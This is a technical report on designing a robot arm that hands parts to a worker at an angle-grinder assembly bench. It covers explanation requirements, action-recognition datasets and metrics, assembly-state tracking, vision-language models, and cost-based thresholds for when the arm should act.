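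Suppose the worker at the grinder bench saves time by pressing a foot pedal to call for the disc shortly before finishing the guard. The arm fetches the disc and stops short of the bench until the worker has finished tightening the guard.

| Moment | What the worker needs to know | What the system needs to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The arm approaches with the disc | Where it will come in | Whether the worker is still tightening the guard |
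| The arm stops short | Why, and whether to do anything | Which signal caused the stop |
| The arm holds the housing while the worker drives a screw | That the grip will stay closed | Whether the worker has finished |
| The arm is about to release the housing | That the release is coming | Whether the worker is supporting the housing |

The designer can then grade how reliable each dependence is. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) does this for a humanoid robot that opens doors, using colours that range from green for parts that generally work to red for parts that are missing or never work. At the grinder bench, the grip might be green and detecting the last turn yellow. Detecting whether the worker is supporting the housing would probably be red, since a camera can show a hand under the housing but not whether the hand is carrying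 the weight.

A red entry doesn't always require better recognition. The worker can press a button to release the housing, so the camera system doesn't have to infer anything at that moment.

### What different people ask

When a robot arm stops, people in different roles have different questions. The operator wants to know whether they need to do anything. A maintenance technician asks which sensor stopped the arm and how often that has happened this week. A safety manager asks whether the arm could hit someone if the action label were wrong, and an engineer asks why the model still gave the label "tightening" three seconds after the last turn.

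Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, asked about such differences at REHAU, a German manufacturer planning an assistant to suggest machine settings. The interviewees thought operators would want explanations of two or three sentences, on request, perhaps with pictures but without graphs or formulae. Process engineers would want to examine everything that went wrong and the model as a whole. For that they would need a small model, with no more than 15 to 20 rules in the example discussed.

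One interviewee also warned against tailoring explanations to individual operators, because team leaders and engineers who came to help would find a different display at every machine. This is a good reason to show everyone at the bench the same message and keep the detail in a log.

The evidence on operators is limited, however. Heider and colleagues conducted one pilot interview and four main ones, and none of the main interviewees was working as an operator at the time. Two had started out as operators, and the others relied on what they had seen of operators' work.

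The best source on maintenance and safety staff is Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), a white paper based on 36 interviews. The interviewees included only two service technicians, three safety engineers and two certification engineers. The technicians wanted to know how certain the AI was and to trace an alarm to its root cause. Interviewees reported that authorities generally don't accept statistics such as accuracy as proof of safety, but disagreed about whether a certifier has to understand a model or can test it from the outside.

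A safety manager therefore mostly needs evidence about the scanner and the force limits. Even an excellent explanation of the action label would not answer the question about a collision.

### Technical and operational explanations

Pereira and colleagues contrast operational explanations with technical ones, which show how a model produced its output. They illustrate the difference with a fatigue dashboard from *Wearable network for multilevel physical fatigue prediction in manufacturing workers* (Mohapatra, Aravind and colleagues, 2024).

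Mohapatra and colleagues put six wearable sensors on each of 43 people, who laid composite sheets or fastened wire harnesses for about an hour while wearing weighted vests. The participants rated their own fatigue from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. Its average error was 2.27 points, so someone with a predicted rating of 5 could easily have reported a 3 or a 7.

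Most of the participants in this study were university students in a laboratory, with an average age of about 25, although Pereira and colleagues place the study in a real plant. The researchers also tried the system at two factories, but collected only three questionnaires there and lost a quarter of the sensor data to problems such as sweat.

The researchers used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to score how much each input contributed to the model's output. Maximum heart rate and the rotation speed of a chest sensor were among the top predictors. This is useful to someone who wants to improve the model or remove a sensor, but a worker or shift supervisor who sees it still doesn't know what to change. The dashboard displays vital signs and a fatigue score, and whoever reads it has to decide what to change about the schedule or the bench.

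Pereira and colleagues would prefer an instruction such as "lower the bench 85 cm to reduce overhead reaching", which presumably means to a height of 85 cm. Rewording the SHAP scores could not produce that instruction, because the sensors never measured the bench. The system would need data on the bench and the worker's reach. Someone would also have to establish that reaching overhead was causing the fatigue, since a high heart rate, for example, can be a sign of fatigue without being its cause. An operational explanation therefore often needs extra measurements and knowledge of the work. Without them, a practical-sounding instruction could be worse than a chart, because people might follow it.

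Technical explanations can also be operational in some settings. In the EXPLAIN guidebook, power plant operators rated feature importance as the most helpful part of an anomaly dashboard, since it could guide a colleague to the fault. It could do this because the inputs were sensors on particular pieces of equipment, which somebody can go and repair. At the grinder bench, a heatmap over a badly fitted guard could help for the same reason.

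The fatigue study also shows why a requirement should state who the test must include. The model performed about 21% worse on average for people who were not in its training data. Pereira and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between demographic groups, but they compared people in the training data with people outside it, and a sample of mostly young men could hardly show whether demographics were the cause. Either way, the test for the grinder bench must use workers who do not appear in the training recordings.

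Some participants were reluctant to report high fatigue, and the researchers suspected that factory workers would worry about drawing management's attention. The same worry could distort interviews about what explanations workers need, so supervisors should not sit in on them.

### Putting a cost on each error

Mohapatra and colleagues treated it as worse to underestimate a worker's fatigue than to overestimate it. They trained their model with a linear-exponential loss, a penalty that in its standard form is

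loss = e^(ad) − ad − 1

where d is the reported fatigue minus the predicted fatigue and a is a positive number that the designer chooses. The penalty grows exponentially when the prediction is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high. With this loss, the share of predictions that were too low fell from 71% to 38%. The formula can't determine how much worse an underestimate is, though. A person has to decide that when choosing a.

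At the grinder bench, the worker and the designer can measure each error by how many seconds the worker loses. If the system misses that the worker is still tightening, the arm comes in early, and the worker has to stop, send the arm back and pick up the screw again, which takes 20 seconds. If the system gives a false alarm by still outputting "tightening" after the worker has finished, the worker reads the message and presses a "finished" button, which takes 5 seconds.

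Let p be the probability that the worker has finished. Bringing the arm in loses 20(1 − p) seconds on average, and keeping it back loses 5p seconds. The two are equal when p is 20/25, or 0.8, so the arm should come in only above that value. This assumes the system's probabilities are accurate.

Seconds of waiting time are a fair measure only because the scanner and force limits prevent injury whatever the label is. Nobody should accept a risk of injury to reduce waiting time.

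### Six requirements for the grinder bench

The values below are illustrative and assume a shift of 80 grinders, with one disc handover each. Trials in the recordings by Wen and colleagues last just over four minutes on average, so assembling 80 grinders would take a little under six hours. The values also assume that calling for the disc early saves 5 seconds per grinder, or 400 seconds per shift, and that the workers and their supervisor agree to lose no more than a fifth of that saving to recognition errors.

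| Requirement | Illustrative value | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | "Tightening the guard", "finished with the guard" and "unsure" | One label for each response: wait and give the reason, come in, or wait and show only "waiting" |
| Permitted delay | The label changes within 1 second of the last turn | The worker needs 4 seconds to put down the screwdriver and turn to the arm, which needs 3 seconds to come in |
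| Misses and false alarms | Per 80 handovers, at most 2 early arrivals and 8 unnecessary waits | Half of the 80-second allowance for each: 2 × 20 seconds and 8 × 5 seconds |
| Explanation content | The cause and the worker's next step, in two short sentences; the cause matches the controller's log every time | The length follows the REHAU interviews; the software can copy the cause from the log, so any mismatch is a bug |
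| Time to deliver the explanation | Within 0.5 seconds of the stop | Workers look up about 1 second after the arm stops, and half of that leaves a margin |
| Comprehension | For each cause of a stop, 18 of 20 workers take the right next step without help | If workers misread one message in ten, 8 unnecessary waits lead to less than one misunderstanding per shift |

The list of labels is deliberately short. On Wen and colleagues' recordings, the best model scored 71.5 out of 100 at finding the coarse steps of the job but only 28.0 at finding the detailed actions of the left hand. Labels more detailed than the arm can use would therefore add errors without any benefit.

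The comprehension test should include messages that are wrong. If the screen shows "Waiting: you are still tightening the guard. Press the button if you have finished" to a worker who has finished, the correct response is to press the button. Asking workers whether the message was clear is not enough, because people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. Workers should also take the test at the bench, wearing gloves and ear protection. Twenty workers are enough to reveal a bad message but not to prove a 90% success rate, so acceptance testing needs a larger sample.

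A team can check its list for gaps against *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 361 published requirements into six broad categories and fits 412 of 448 further requirements into the same scheme. One category covers the human's authority over the robot. The table above has no requirement on who may send the arm away or switch it off, so the team would need to add one. Another category is performance monitoring, which includes detecting operator fatigue. The team may leave that category empty to protect privacy, but it should record the decision.

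If the camera system fails to meet the limits on early arrivals and unnecessary waits, the team should not simply raise the limits, because they have an alternative that doesn't require recognising the worker's actions. The worker presses the pedal only after finishing the guard, which adds 5 seconds per grinder.

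## Recognising what the worker is doing

A camera system's ability to meet the grinder bench's limits on errors and delay depends on a series of steps. Sensors record the worker, and software locates the body, hands, parts and tools. A trained model labels each video frame, and the system joins neighbouring frames with the same label into segments, such as "tightening the guard" from second 12 to second 24. Finally, the system works out which parts are on the grinder, either from the segments or directly from the picture.

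### Cameras, wearables and skeletons

A fixed camera always covers the same area and the worker doesn't have to wear anything, but hands, tools and the robot arm often block the view. A head-worn camera usually points at whatever the worker is looking at, but the worker has to wear it for a whole shift, and the picture swings away from the bench whenever they look elsewhere.

Motion sensors on the wrists are an alternative. For *OpenMarcie*, Bello, Ray and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people who worked on a bicycle or built a 3D printer while wearing cameras, motion sensors and microphones. They trained a separate model for each sensor to recognise 12 activities, and tested each one on people not in the training data. In the bicycle task, the right wrist sensor scored 0.81 out of 1, the worn camera 0.73, and the two together 0.85. In the printer task, the three scores were 0.67, 0.66 and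 0.69. Sound alone scored much lower in both tasks.

The wrist sensor probably did well because screwing and hammering have distinctive movements. The sensor can't show whether the screw is going into the guard or the housing. The two sensors were also paired with different types of model, which may explain part of the gap.

A better reason to combine sensors is that they fail at different times. In *From Human Perception and Action Recognition to Causal Understanding of Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghidoni, Terreran and colleagues describe plans for a workcell where one person and a robot lay large pieces of carbon-fibre fabric. They wanted motion sensors alongside the cameras so that the robot could carry on when something briefly blocked the view.

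The designer also has to choose between the full camera image and a skeleton. A skeleton protects privacy and takes less computing power to process, but it leaves out the parts and tools. It can also be inaccurate. In *A vision-based framework for human behavior understanding in industrial assembly lines*, Papoutsakis, Bakalos and colleagues (2024) compared a ready-made pose estimator, the software that produces skeletons, with a motion-capture suit on line workers assembling car doors. The estimator misplaced joints by 138 mm on average and hands by 172 mm. Adapting it to the site, which the researchers had not done, would presumably help. With errors of that size, a skeleton can show that the worker is reaching towards the tray but not which part the worker is touching.

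To find parts and tools, engineers usually train a detector on pictures of the particular product. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance*, Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues (2026) trained one for a pneumatic piston at the research institute Fraunhofer Italia, using 942 images from a camera above the bench. On images not used for training, 97% of the detections were correct, but the detector missed 13% of the parts and tools. Ready-made detectors could not reliably tell apart the piston's front and rear covers, which look alike. The team also stopped using depth data because reflective metal left gaps in it, and a grinder's metal parts could do the same.

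### From frames to segments

*ENIGMA-360* (2026), another dataset of industrial work, defines temporal action segmentation as labelling every frame of a long recording to find where each action starts and ends. Most current methods start with a network already trained on a large collection of videos. The network converts each short clip, often 16 frames or about half a second, into a list of numbers called features. A second model takes the features of the whole recording and outputs the labels.

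Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Polyphony* why two-handed work is hard to label this way. The hands sometimes cooperate and sometimes do unrelated things. The same action looks different depending on which hand does it. When a single model learns both hands, it can learn mostly from the dominant one. Some actions also look almost identical on video, such as screwing a nut onto a bolt and screwing it onto a shaft.

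During training, the method alternates between the two hands and teaches the model to match each clip with a written description of the verb, part, target and tool. A final stage starts from random labels and refines them in five passes, using information from both hands.

Raw labels tend to flicker, so a system usually waits until a new label has lasted a few frames before acting on it. A longer wait reduces false changes, but it uses up part of the one-second limit for a label to change at the grinder bench.

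The designer must also decide how detailed the labels should be. For the disc handover, a coarse step such as "mounting the guard" is enough if the system can tell accurately when the step ends. Labelling each hand's actions separately would show more, for example that the left hand has let go of the guard, but it takes a lot of work. Wen and colleagues needed five annotators and seven months to label 8 hours of grinder work at several levels of detail, and another 11 people to check the labels.

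### How to read the scores

The simplest measure is frame accuracy, the share of frames with the correct label, but it hides flicker. If a model labels a 24-second action correctly except for ten separate frames, its accuracy is almost perfect, but the arm might receive ten false signals that the worker has finished. The edit score penalises these errors because it compares only the order of the segments, not their length. It falls with each segment that someone would have to add, delete or change to get the true sequence.

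The most common measure is F1@50, which requires a predicted segment to have the right label and to overlap sufficiently with a true one. Suppose the model outputs "tightening the guard" from second 10 to second 20, while the worker really tightened it from second 12 to second 24. The two segments share 8 seconds and together cover 14:

overlap = (20 − 12) / (24 − 10) = 8/14 ≈ 0.57

This is above 0.50, so the prediction counts as correct. The F1 score then combines correct predictions, false ones and missed segments:

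F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed)

If a recording has 10 true segments and the model outputs 12, of which 7 are correct, there are 5 false segments and 3 missed ones. The score is 14/22, or 0.64, which papers usually write as 64.

However, the prediction in this example ends 4 seconds early, so at the grinder bench the arm would have moved in while the worker was still turning the screw. A model could therefore score 100 at F1@50 and still fail the one-second requirement at every handover.

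A boundary score is closer to what the arm needs. *Lag-aware cross-hand alignment for dual-hand action segmentation* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) counts a predicted change of label as correct if it falls within half a second of a true change, whatever the labels are. The paper improves on Zheng and colleagues' method by accounting for the hands often changing actions at slightly different moments. In nearly half of the cases, a change in one hand went with a related change in the other, typically 0.7 to 0.8 seconds apart. Deliberately misaligning the two timelines as a control reduced the share to about 20%.

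The improved method scored 60 on boundaries in HA-ViD, a dataset of industrial assembly, and 48 in ATTACH, the cabinet-assembly dataset by Aganian and colleagues. Its F1@50 scores, averaged over both hands, were 42 on HA-ViD and 22 on ATTACH. The people in the ATTACH test did not appear in the training data.

Those scores also depend on later frames, which are not available at a bench where the arm has to react live. The standard method centres each clip on the frame it labels, so half of the clip comes from later in the video. When Ziaeetabar rebuilt the pipeline to use only current and past frames, the F1@50 score on ATTACH fell only slightly, from 21.8 to 21.1. The published speeds leave out the time needed to compute the features, so they don't show whether the complete system would react quickly enough.

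### Results from the angle-grinder recordings

IMPACT, the dataset by Wen and colleagues, is the closest public match to the grinder bench. Four fixed cameras filmed the 112 trials from above, the front and both sides, and participants wore glasses with a fifth camera. The recordings cover 8 hours of work and total 39.5 hours of footage across the five views. One model of commercial grinder appears in 92 trials and another in 20.

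Earlier datasets usually have more people but simpler products or less detailed labels. The figures below come from Wen and colleagues' comparison, except for the detail that HA-ViD also labels each hand, which comes from Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Product | People | Hours of work | Labels each hand | Labels mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA ASM | Furniture | 48 | 11.7 | No | No |
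| Assembly101 | Toy vehicles | 53 | 42.8 | No | Yes |
| HA4M | Gear train | 41 | 5.9 | No | No |
| ATTACH | Cabinet | 42 | 17.2 | Yes | No |
| HA-ViD | Industrial parts | 30 | 29.0 | Yes | Yes |
| IndustReal | Construction toy | 27 | 5.8 | No | Yes |
| IMPACT | Angle grinder | 13 | 8.0 | Yes | Yes, and recovery |

Wen and colleagues trained four segmentation models and tested them under increasingly difficult conditions. The table shows F1@50 scores for two of them, FACT and ASQuery, both using features from the pre-trained network VideoMAEv2.

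| Test | FACT: steps | FACT: left / right hand | ASQuery: steps | ASQuery: left / right hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar workers and grinders | 72 | 58 / 67 | 39 | 16 / 19 |
| New workers | 43 | 7 / 8 | 37 | 15 / 18 |
| New grinder model | 16 | 6 / 5 | 40 | 18 / 19 |
| Trained on fixed cameras, tested on the glasses | 15 | 1 / 3 | 39 | 17 / 22 |

In their text, Wen and colleagues compare a score of 72 for coarse steps with 28 for left-hand actions, but the two scores come from different sets of features. With features from I3D, an older network, FACT scored 58 on steps and 28 on left-hand actions. With VideoMAEv2 features, the scores were 72 on steps and 58 on left-hand actions. Hand actions are harder in both cases, but the gap is 30 points with I3D and 14 with VideoMAEv2.

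The drop for new workers matters more. Each person repeated the job many times, and the first test divided the trials at random, so FACT could learn from a worker's other trials before labelling a new one. When it was tested on workers who were not in its training data, its score for steps fell from 72 to 43, and its scores for hand actions fell nearly to zero. Presumably people mount a guard in much the same sequence but grip and turn things differently.

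ASQuery was far less accurate on familiar workers, but its accuracy hardly changed under any of the harder tests. It scored slightly higher on the new grinder, perhaps because those trials were easier. A factory that introduces a new product every few months might therefore prefer ASQuery despite its lower accuracy on familiar workers. For new workers on a familiar product, FACT is still slightly better at recognising steps.

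All of these scores fall far short of what the grinder bench requires, but they can't be applied to it directly. IMPACT has 26 coarse steps, while the arm needs only three labels, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. A factory would be harder in other respects. Wen and colleagues worked in a laboratory with controlled lighting and a fixed workstation, and their participants were 19 to 27 years old. An experienced 55-year-old assembler may well move differently from all of them.

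### Working out the state of the product

Several stages of a job can share one action label. For example, "driving a screw" fits every screw on the guard. *Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2026) compares five ways to infer the current stage of a job from a stream of action labels that contains errors.

The simplest method keeps an ordered list of stages and moves on when three labels in a row match the next stage. If the next stage repeats the same action, the method moves on once the average time for that action has passed. A second version also takes into account how much the duration usually varies. A third is a hidden Markov model, which assigns a probability to every stage and updates it with each new label:

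P(stage now) ∝ P(label | stage) × Σ P(stage | previous stage) × P(previous stage)

Fant-Male and Pieters's settings give the worker a probability of 0.7 of still being in the same stage at each update, 0.225 of having reached the next one, and 0.075 of having skipped to the one after. The recogniser outputs the right label with a probability of 0.7. Suppose the job has four kinds of action, so each wrong label has a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the system is certain that the worker is tightening the guard.

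If the recogniser now outputs an action that belongs much later in the job, the label fits none of the three possible stages. "Tightening the guard" stays at 70%, so the mistake has no effect. If the recogniser instead outputs the action of the next stage too early, the three stages get weights of 0.07, 0.1575 and 0.0075. Dividing by their sum gives the next stage a probability of 67%, so a single wrong label is enough to make it the most likely stage.

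This kind of reasoning corrects labels that make no sense at that point in the job. It is much worse at correcting a plausible label that comes too early, which brings the arm in while the worker is still tightening. The designer could make early switches less likely by raising the probability of staying in the same stage, but the model would then detect real changes later.

Fant-Male and Pieters tested the methods on recordings of people assembling IKEA furniture and a gear train. On the furniture, the simple list scored 82 out of 100 with perfect labels and still 78 when the researchers replaced 30% of the labels at random. A real recogniser was wrong about a third of the time. With its labels, the simple list scored 37 and the best of the five methods scored 46. Random errors rarely produce three identical wrong labels in a row, but a real recogniser probably makes the same mistake for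 seconds at a time. Tests with artificial noise can therefore make a state tracker look much better than it is.

The gear train was difficult for a different reason. The recogniser was right 89% of the time, but the best score for identifying stages was 57, and even perfect labels raised it only to 64. The worker fits the same kind of part three times in a row, and the labels alone don't show where one ends and the next begins. A neural network trained on complete examples of the job did best here, but it scored only 21 on the furniture, where people varied the order more. Fant-Male and Pieters suggest adding data on the objects themselves.

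A grinder bench needs this even more, because the five methods assume one fixed order and workers can assemble a grinder in several different orders. In IMPACT, models use the front camera to classify each of 17 components as correctly fitted, missing or wrongly fitted. The best, a network called MS-TCN++, scored 0.93 on the state at the end of a trial but only 0.33 on detecting the moments when a component's state changed. The first score is less impressive than it looks, because most trials presumably end with the grinder fully assembled or fully taken apart, so a program could often guess the final state without the video. When reporting completed steps, MS-TCN++ was also 8.5 seconds late on average.

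All these state results come from familiar workers, because Wen and colleagues did not run the harder tests for this task. The scores would probably be lower for new workers, as they were for the action labels.

### Mistakes and recovery

Models perform worst when a worker most needs help. Wen and colleagues also asked their models to classify each hand's work as normal, anomalous or recovering from an anomaly. LTContext classified 90% of left-hand frames correctly but detected no anomalies. A program that always output "normal" would do about as well, because anomalies are rare. DiffAct had the best F1 scores for anomalies, at 14 for the left hand and 21 for the right, but it raised so many false alarms for the left hand that its accuracy there was 6%. F1 scores for recovery were close to zero for the left hand and at most 6 for the right.

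Recovery is so rare in the recordings that a model has little to learn from. It can also look much like the mistake it corrects. A worker who takes the guard off to turn it round makes the same movements as one who takes it off by accident, and only the state of the grinder shows the difference. Ghidoni and colleagues note more generally that similar gestures can have different meanings depending on what is happening in the workcell.

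*PROVIA* (2026), a method for detecting mistakes live from a head-worn camera, keeps two records. One lists everything the person did, including mistakes and corrections, and the other tracks how much of the procedure is correctly complete. If a worker fits a guard backwards, only the first record changes. The paper also sets a limit on false alarms, since each one interrupts the person, and notes that an alarm is most useful before the next step begins.

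Forgotten steps are even harder to detect, because there is no action to recognise. The system in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026), a study of cooking videos, identifies them only after the video ends. On an assembly bench, a camera that checks the part itself can catch them sooner. If a washer must go on before the disc, the system should look for the washer when the worker reaches for the disc, since the disc will then hide it.

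### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures or video, often without training on the particular product, which could remove most of the labelling work. On IMPACT, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 for putting completed steps in the right order, against 0.21 for MS-TCN++. But it reported the steps 19 seconds late on average, against 8.5 seconds for MS-TCN++, and scored only 0.10 on changes of state. It scored 0.81 on the final state, so it may suit checking a finished grinder better than timing a handover.

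Older open models did worse on a simpler question. *From Instructions to Assistance* (2026) tested whether eight of them could tell, from video frames and a page of the manual, if a person had completed the step shown on that page. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and guessing would give 50%.

More recently, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, tested 26 vision-language models on documenting physical work, mainly with computer-generated images. The top models largely solved questions whose answer was text in the picture, such as a label, but were weak at reading measurements and at judging small parts and spatial relations. At the grinder bench, such a model might read the serial number reliably but miss a guard fitted backwards.

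Researchers disagree about how well these models detect mistakes. A survey, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), calls current models brittle at detecting them as they happen. *Speak When You See It*, a November 2026 paper on task assistants, cites work by Ozsoy and colleagues titled *The unreasonable effectiveness of VLMs for zero-shot procedural mistake detection*. The models also improve quickly, so a purchase should not be based on one Gemini version's result on one dataset.

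Combining such a model with an explicit record of the job may be more useful. *ProcAgent* (2026), an assistant for assembly tasks, did better on every measure of answer quality than a single model that received only the question and the five most recent camera frames. The baseline was a small model, so a larger one might narrow the gap, but no model can determine from those five frames whether the worker fitted a washer two minutes ago.

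Another approach is to adapt a video model using very few recordings. *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026) describes a system that takes about an hour to process an expert's recording. The system recommended the right next step 76% of the time after one demonstration and 84% after four. It was tested on a separate recording of the same task, which is too little evidence to show how well it would work for a range of workers. If further tests confirm the result, product changes would be much cheaper than they are with months of labelling.

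### Evidence from real workplaces

Results from working factories are scarce. The best published example is the car-door study by Papoutsakis and colleagues, in which line workers in a car plant simulated their normal job for the cameras. A model used the positions of the worker's joints and the door to classify which part of the job was under way. These parts lasted 42 seconds on average. The model achieved an AUC of 0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

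That number is impressive for coarse steps in a cluttered setting, but the production line may have made the task easier. The doors travel on a belt at constant speed and the workers follow a fixed sequence, so the door's position alone gives a good idea of how far the worker has got. There is no such clue when someone uses a grinder at a bench. The data cover only 25 work cycles, and the researchers do not state whether the same workers appeared in both training and test data. *From Observation to Action* (2025) adds about 10 hours of video from a real electric-motor assembly line, two hours of it labelled for testing, but it aims to find reusable movements for training robots.

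The piston system by Delphin and colleagues comes closer to what a grinder bench needs, although they tested it in a laboratory. It relies more on where things happen than on recognising movements. The designers divide the bench into regions, such as the box for each part. The system registers an event only if the picture changes in a region and the tracked hand is there too, both for more than a moment. An arm passing over a box therefore does not count as a pick.

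Two programs called finite-state machines then interpret the events. One follows a single manipulation from start to finish. The other holds the list of stages, some in a fixed order and some in any order, and passes a stage only if the part, tool, orientation and hand path are all acceptable. If the system misses an event, the worker can advance it manually, and the system logs the intervention.

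Eight employees without assembly experience completed 70 valid trials. The logs show 11 missed events in 677 stage records, or 1.6%. If each miss causes an unnecessary wait, the grinder bench could tolerate a miss rate about six times as high, because its limit is 8 such waits in 80 handovers. But the researchers did not measure how often the system registered an event that had not happened, and at the grinder bench those errors would bring the arm in early. They did not measure the total delay either, and the part detection ran on a remote server.

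The orientation classifiers varied widely in accuracy. They were right about 96% of the time for the front and rear covers, but only 28.5% of the time for the piston rod, which is worse than guessing among its three classes. The system still used the piston rod classifier during the trials. A similar fault at the grinder bench could make the screen show an instruction, with no sign of uncertainty, to turn round a guard that was already correctly oriented.

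Comparing each worker's hand path with a recording of an expert can also fail people who are doing good work. If the path differs too much, the worker fails the stage and has to repeat it, even if the part is in place. A left-handed assembler or one with a stiff shoulder could fail repeatedly. For the grinder, it would be better to check the guard and leave the movement to the worker.

Watching places transfers well to the grinder bench, with one change. The piston system often infers that a stage is complete when the worker picks up the next part, but here the arm brings it. A better signal would be the worker returning the screwdriver to its holder. This signal depends on where the hand goes rather than on how a particular person turns a screw, so it should work better for new workers than recognising the last turn.

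The signal comes later than the last turn, but it delays the disc only slightly. The worker is ready 4 seconds after the last turn, and the arm needs 3 seconds to come in. If the screwdriver reaches its holder 2 seconds after the last turn, the disc arrives about 1 second late, compared with 5 seconds when the worker presses the pedal late. Workers also put a screwdriver down for other reasons, such as to pick up a dropped screw, so a trial would have to count how often that brings the arm in early.

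## Letting the robot act on what it recognises

When the worker puts the screwdriver back in its holder, the arm can bring in the disc, stay where it is, slow down because a hand is about to cross its path, or take a different route to the bench. Each response depends on different information, and a mistake in each has different consequences.

| Response | What the system has to know | What happens if it is wrong |
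|---|---|---|
| Wait with the disc | What the worker is doing now | The worker waits for nothing, or the arm comes in early |
| Fetch the next part unasked | Which step the worker will do next | The arm brings a part the worker doesn't want yet |
| Slow down | Whether a hand is about to enter the shared area | The arm loses a second, or has to stop abruptly |
| Change path | Where the hand will be about a second from now | The arm makes a needless detour, or finds its way blocked |

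To wait, the robot has to recognise the worker's current action, but its other responses depend on anticipating what the worker will do next, over very different lengths of time. The arm needs about a second's warning to slow down or change its path, and the position and direction of the worker's hand often provide it. To fetch a part, the arm has to reach the tray, grip the part and return, so the system must predict the worker's choice several seconds before the worker acts on it.

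Engineers can make a path adaptive by changing what the motion planner, the software that chooses the arm's path, minimises. A basic planner minimises travel time. An adaptive one also penalises each point on the path where the worker's hand is likely to be, so the arm swings round the back of the housing when the worker is reaching across the front. However, the movement is slightly different each time, so the worker can't learn it. Two fixed routes would probably suit the grinder bench better, because a worker can memorise both.

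### Predicting the next step

The most direct method is to train a video model on recordings to predict the next action from the preceding seconds. On the grinder recordings by Wen and colleagues, the best such model scored 18.4% for a hand's next action. For this score, a prediction counts as correct if the true action is among the model's five best guesses, and rare actions weigh as much as common ones. Picking five of the 137 possible actions at random would score just under 4%.

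The models predicted objects better than complete actions. At best, the correct object was among a model's five guesses 54% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing among 19 objects. Fetching parts mostly depends on predicting the object, so this score is more relevant to a robot arm than the score for complete actions, but the arm can't bring all five parts at once.

In the long-range test, each model could make five predictions of the next five steps, and only its best one counted. The error score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). The best model scored 0.622. Two methods that first recognised the steps and then had a language model continue the list did worse, at 0.667 and 0.790. A small vision-language model with no training on the task scored 0.827, though larger current models might do better.

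Wen and colleagues conclude that beyond two or three steps, the many valid step orders limit forecasts more than anything else. If three parts can go on in any order, there are six possible sequences, and even a perfect model will predict the right one only a sixth of the time if workers have no preference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best model's error was already 0.554 for the next step and rose only to 0.666 by the fifth. It's a reasonable guess that a forecasting model built around the graph of allowed orders would help, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one, and all their forecasts were for familiar workers.

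Höllerich's *Fluency in Dynamic Human-Robot Teaming with Intention Prediction* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bayreuth, starts from such a map of allowed orders. In the prototype, a worker and a robot arm face each other across an assembly station with a depth camera above it. Coloured blocks stand in for parts such as screws and casings.

The system tracks the job with a Petri net, a diagram of places, transitions and tokens. Each place represents a condition, such as "guard fitted", and each transition represents a step in the job. A step can happen only when every place leading into its transition holds a token. It then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. The arrangement of tokens, called the marking, shows how far the job has got.

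Suppose the disc can go on the grinder only after the guard and a washer. The transition "fit the disc" then has two places leading into it, "guard fitted" and "washer fitted", and the worker can fit those two parts in either order. A Petri net is compact. For ten steps that workers can do in any order, it needs ten transitions and twenty places, whereas a list of every possible situation would need 1,024 entries, because each step is either done or not done.

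The system updates the marking using both the objects the camera detects and the areas it can't see, so it can distinguish a part that has gone from one that is behind somebody's arm.

A neural network then predicts the worker's next steps from the ones so far. Its inputs describe where things are on the bench, which can capture habits such as tightening screws from left to right. Höllerich designed these inputs so that the network could train for each user in real time. The Petri net shows only which six sequences are possible, so the neural network could help by using a worker's habits to predict which one is likely. It can't help much with a worker's first grinder of the day unless the system keeps a profile, which is personal data.

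The task model assumes that every action succeeds, that objects stay in fixed positions, and that the worker knows the job and does it in an orderly way. A tray with a slot for each part would keep the parts in fixed positions. It is harder to ensure that every action succeeds, since about 14% of the segments in the grinder recordings were anomalies. A net that contains only correct steps has no marking for a guard fitted backwards. Höllerich accepts that actions fail in practice and handles failure detection outside the task model. The grinder bench would need a similar check, or the arm would bring the disc to a grinder whose guard is on backwards.

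Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, review systems that infer a worker's intention from gaze or from electrical signals in the muscles. They note that noise makes the muscle sensors less effective in practice.

For the grinder bench, the Petri net would be most useful when only one step is possible, because the arm can then fetch the part without predicting the worker's preferences. When several steps are possible, the designer has to decide how probable the predicted step must be before the arm moves.

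### When a guess is worth acting on

Suppose the arm fetches a part without waiting for the worker to press the pedal. A right guess saves the worker B seconds. A wrong guess interrupts the worker and costs C seconds. If the guess is right with probability p, acting on it saves pB − (1 − p)C seconds on average. This is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

With B = 4 and C = 20, the threshold is 20/24, or 0.83. The earlier calculation of each error's consequences gave a threshold of 0.8 for bringing in the disc, which follows from the same formula with B = 5.

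The threshold depends heavily on C. If a wrong guess wasted only 10 seconds, the threshold would fall to 0.71, and if it wasted 40 seconds, it would rise to 0.91. The designer should therefore time some real interruptions at the bench before setting the threshold.

The arm can act on much weaker evidence when a wrong guess does little harm. Suppose a detour round the worker's hand takes 1 second and avoids a 5-second stop if the hand is in the way. A right guess then saves 4 seconds and a wrong one loses 1, so the arm should take the detour whenever the probability exceeds 0.2. A wrong guess about fetching also does less harm if the designer splits the fetch into two steps. On a moderately confident guess, the arm picks up the disc and holds it beside the tray. It moves in only when the system is nearly certain. If the guess was wrong, the arm has wasted a few seconds but hasn't interrupted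 anyone.

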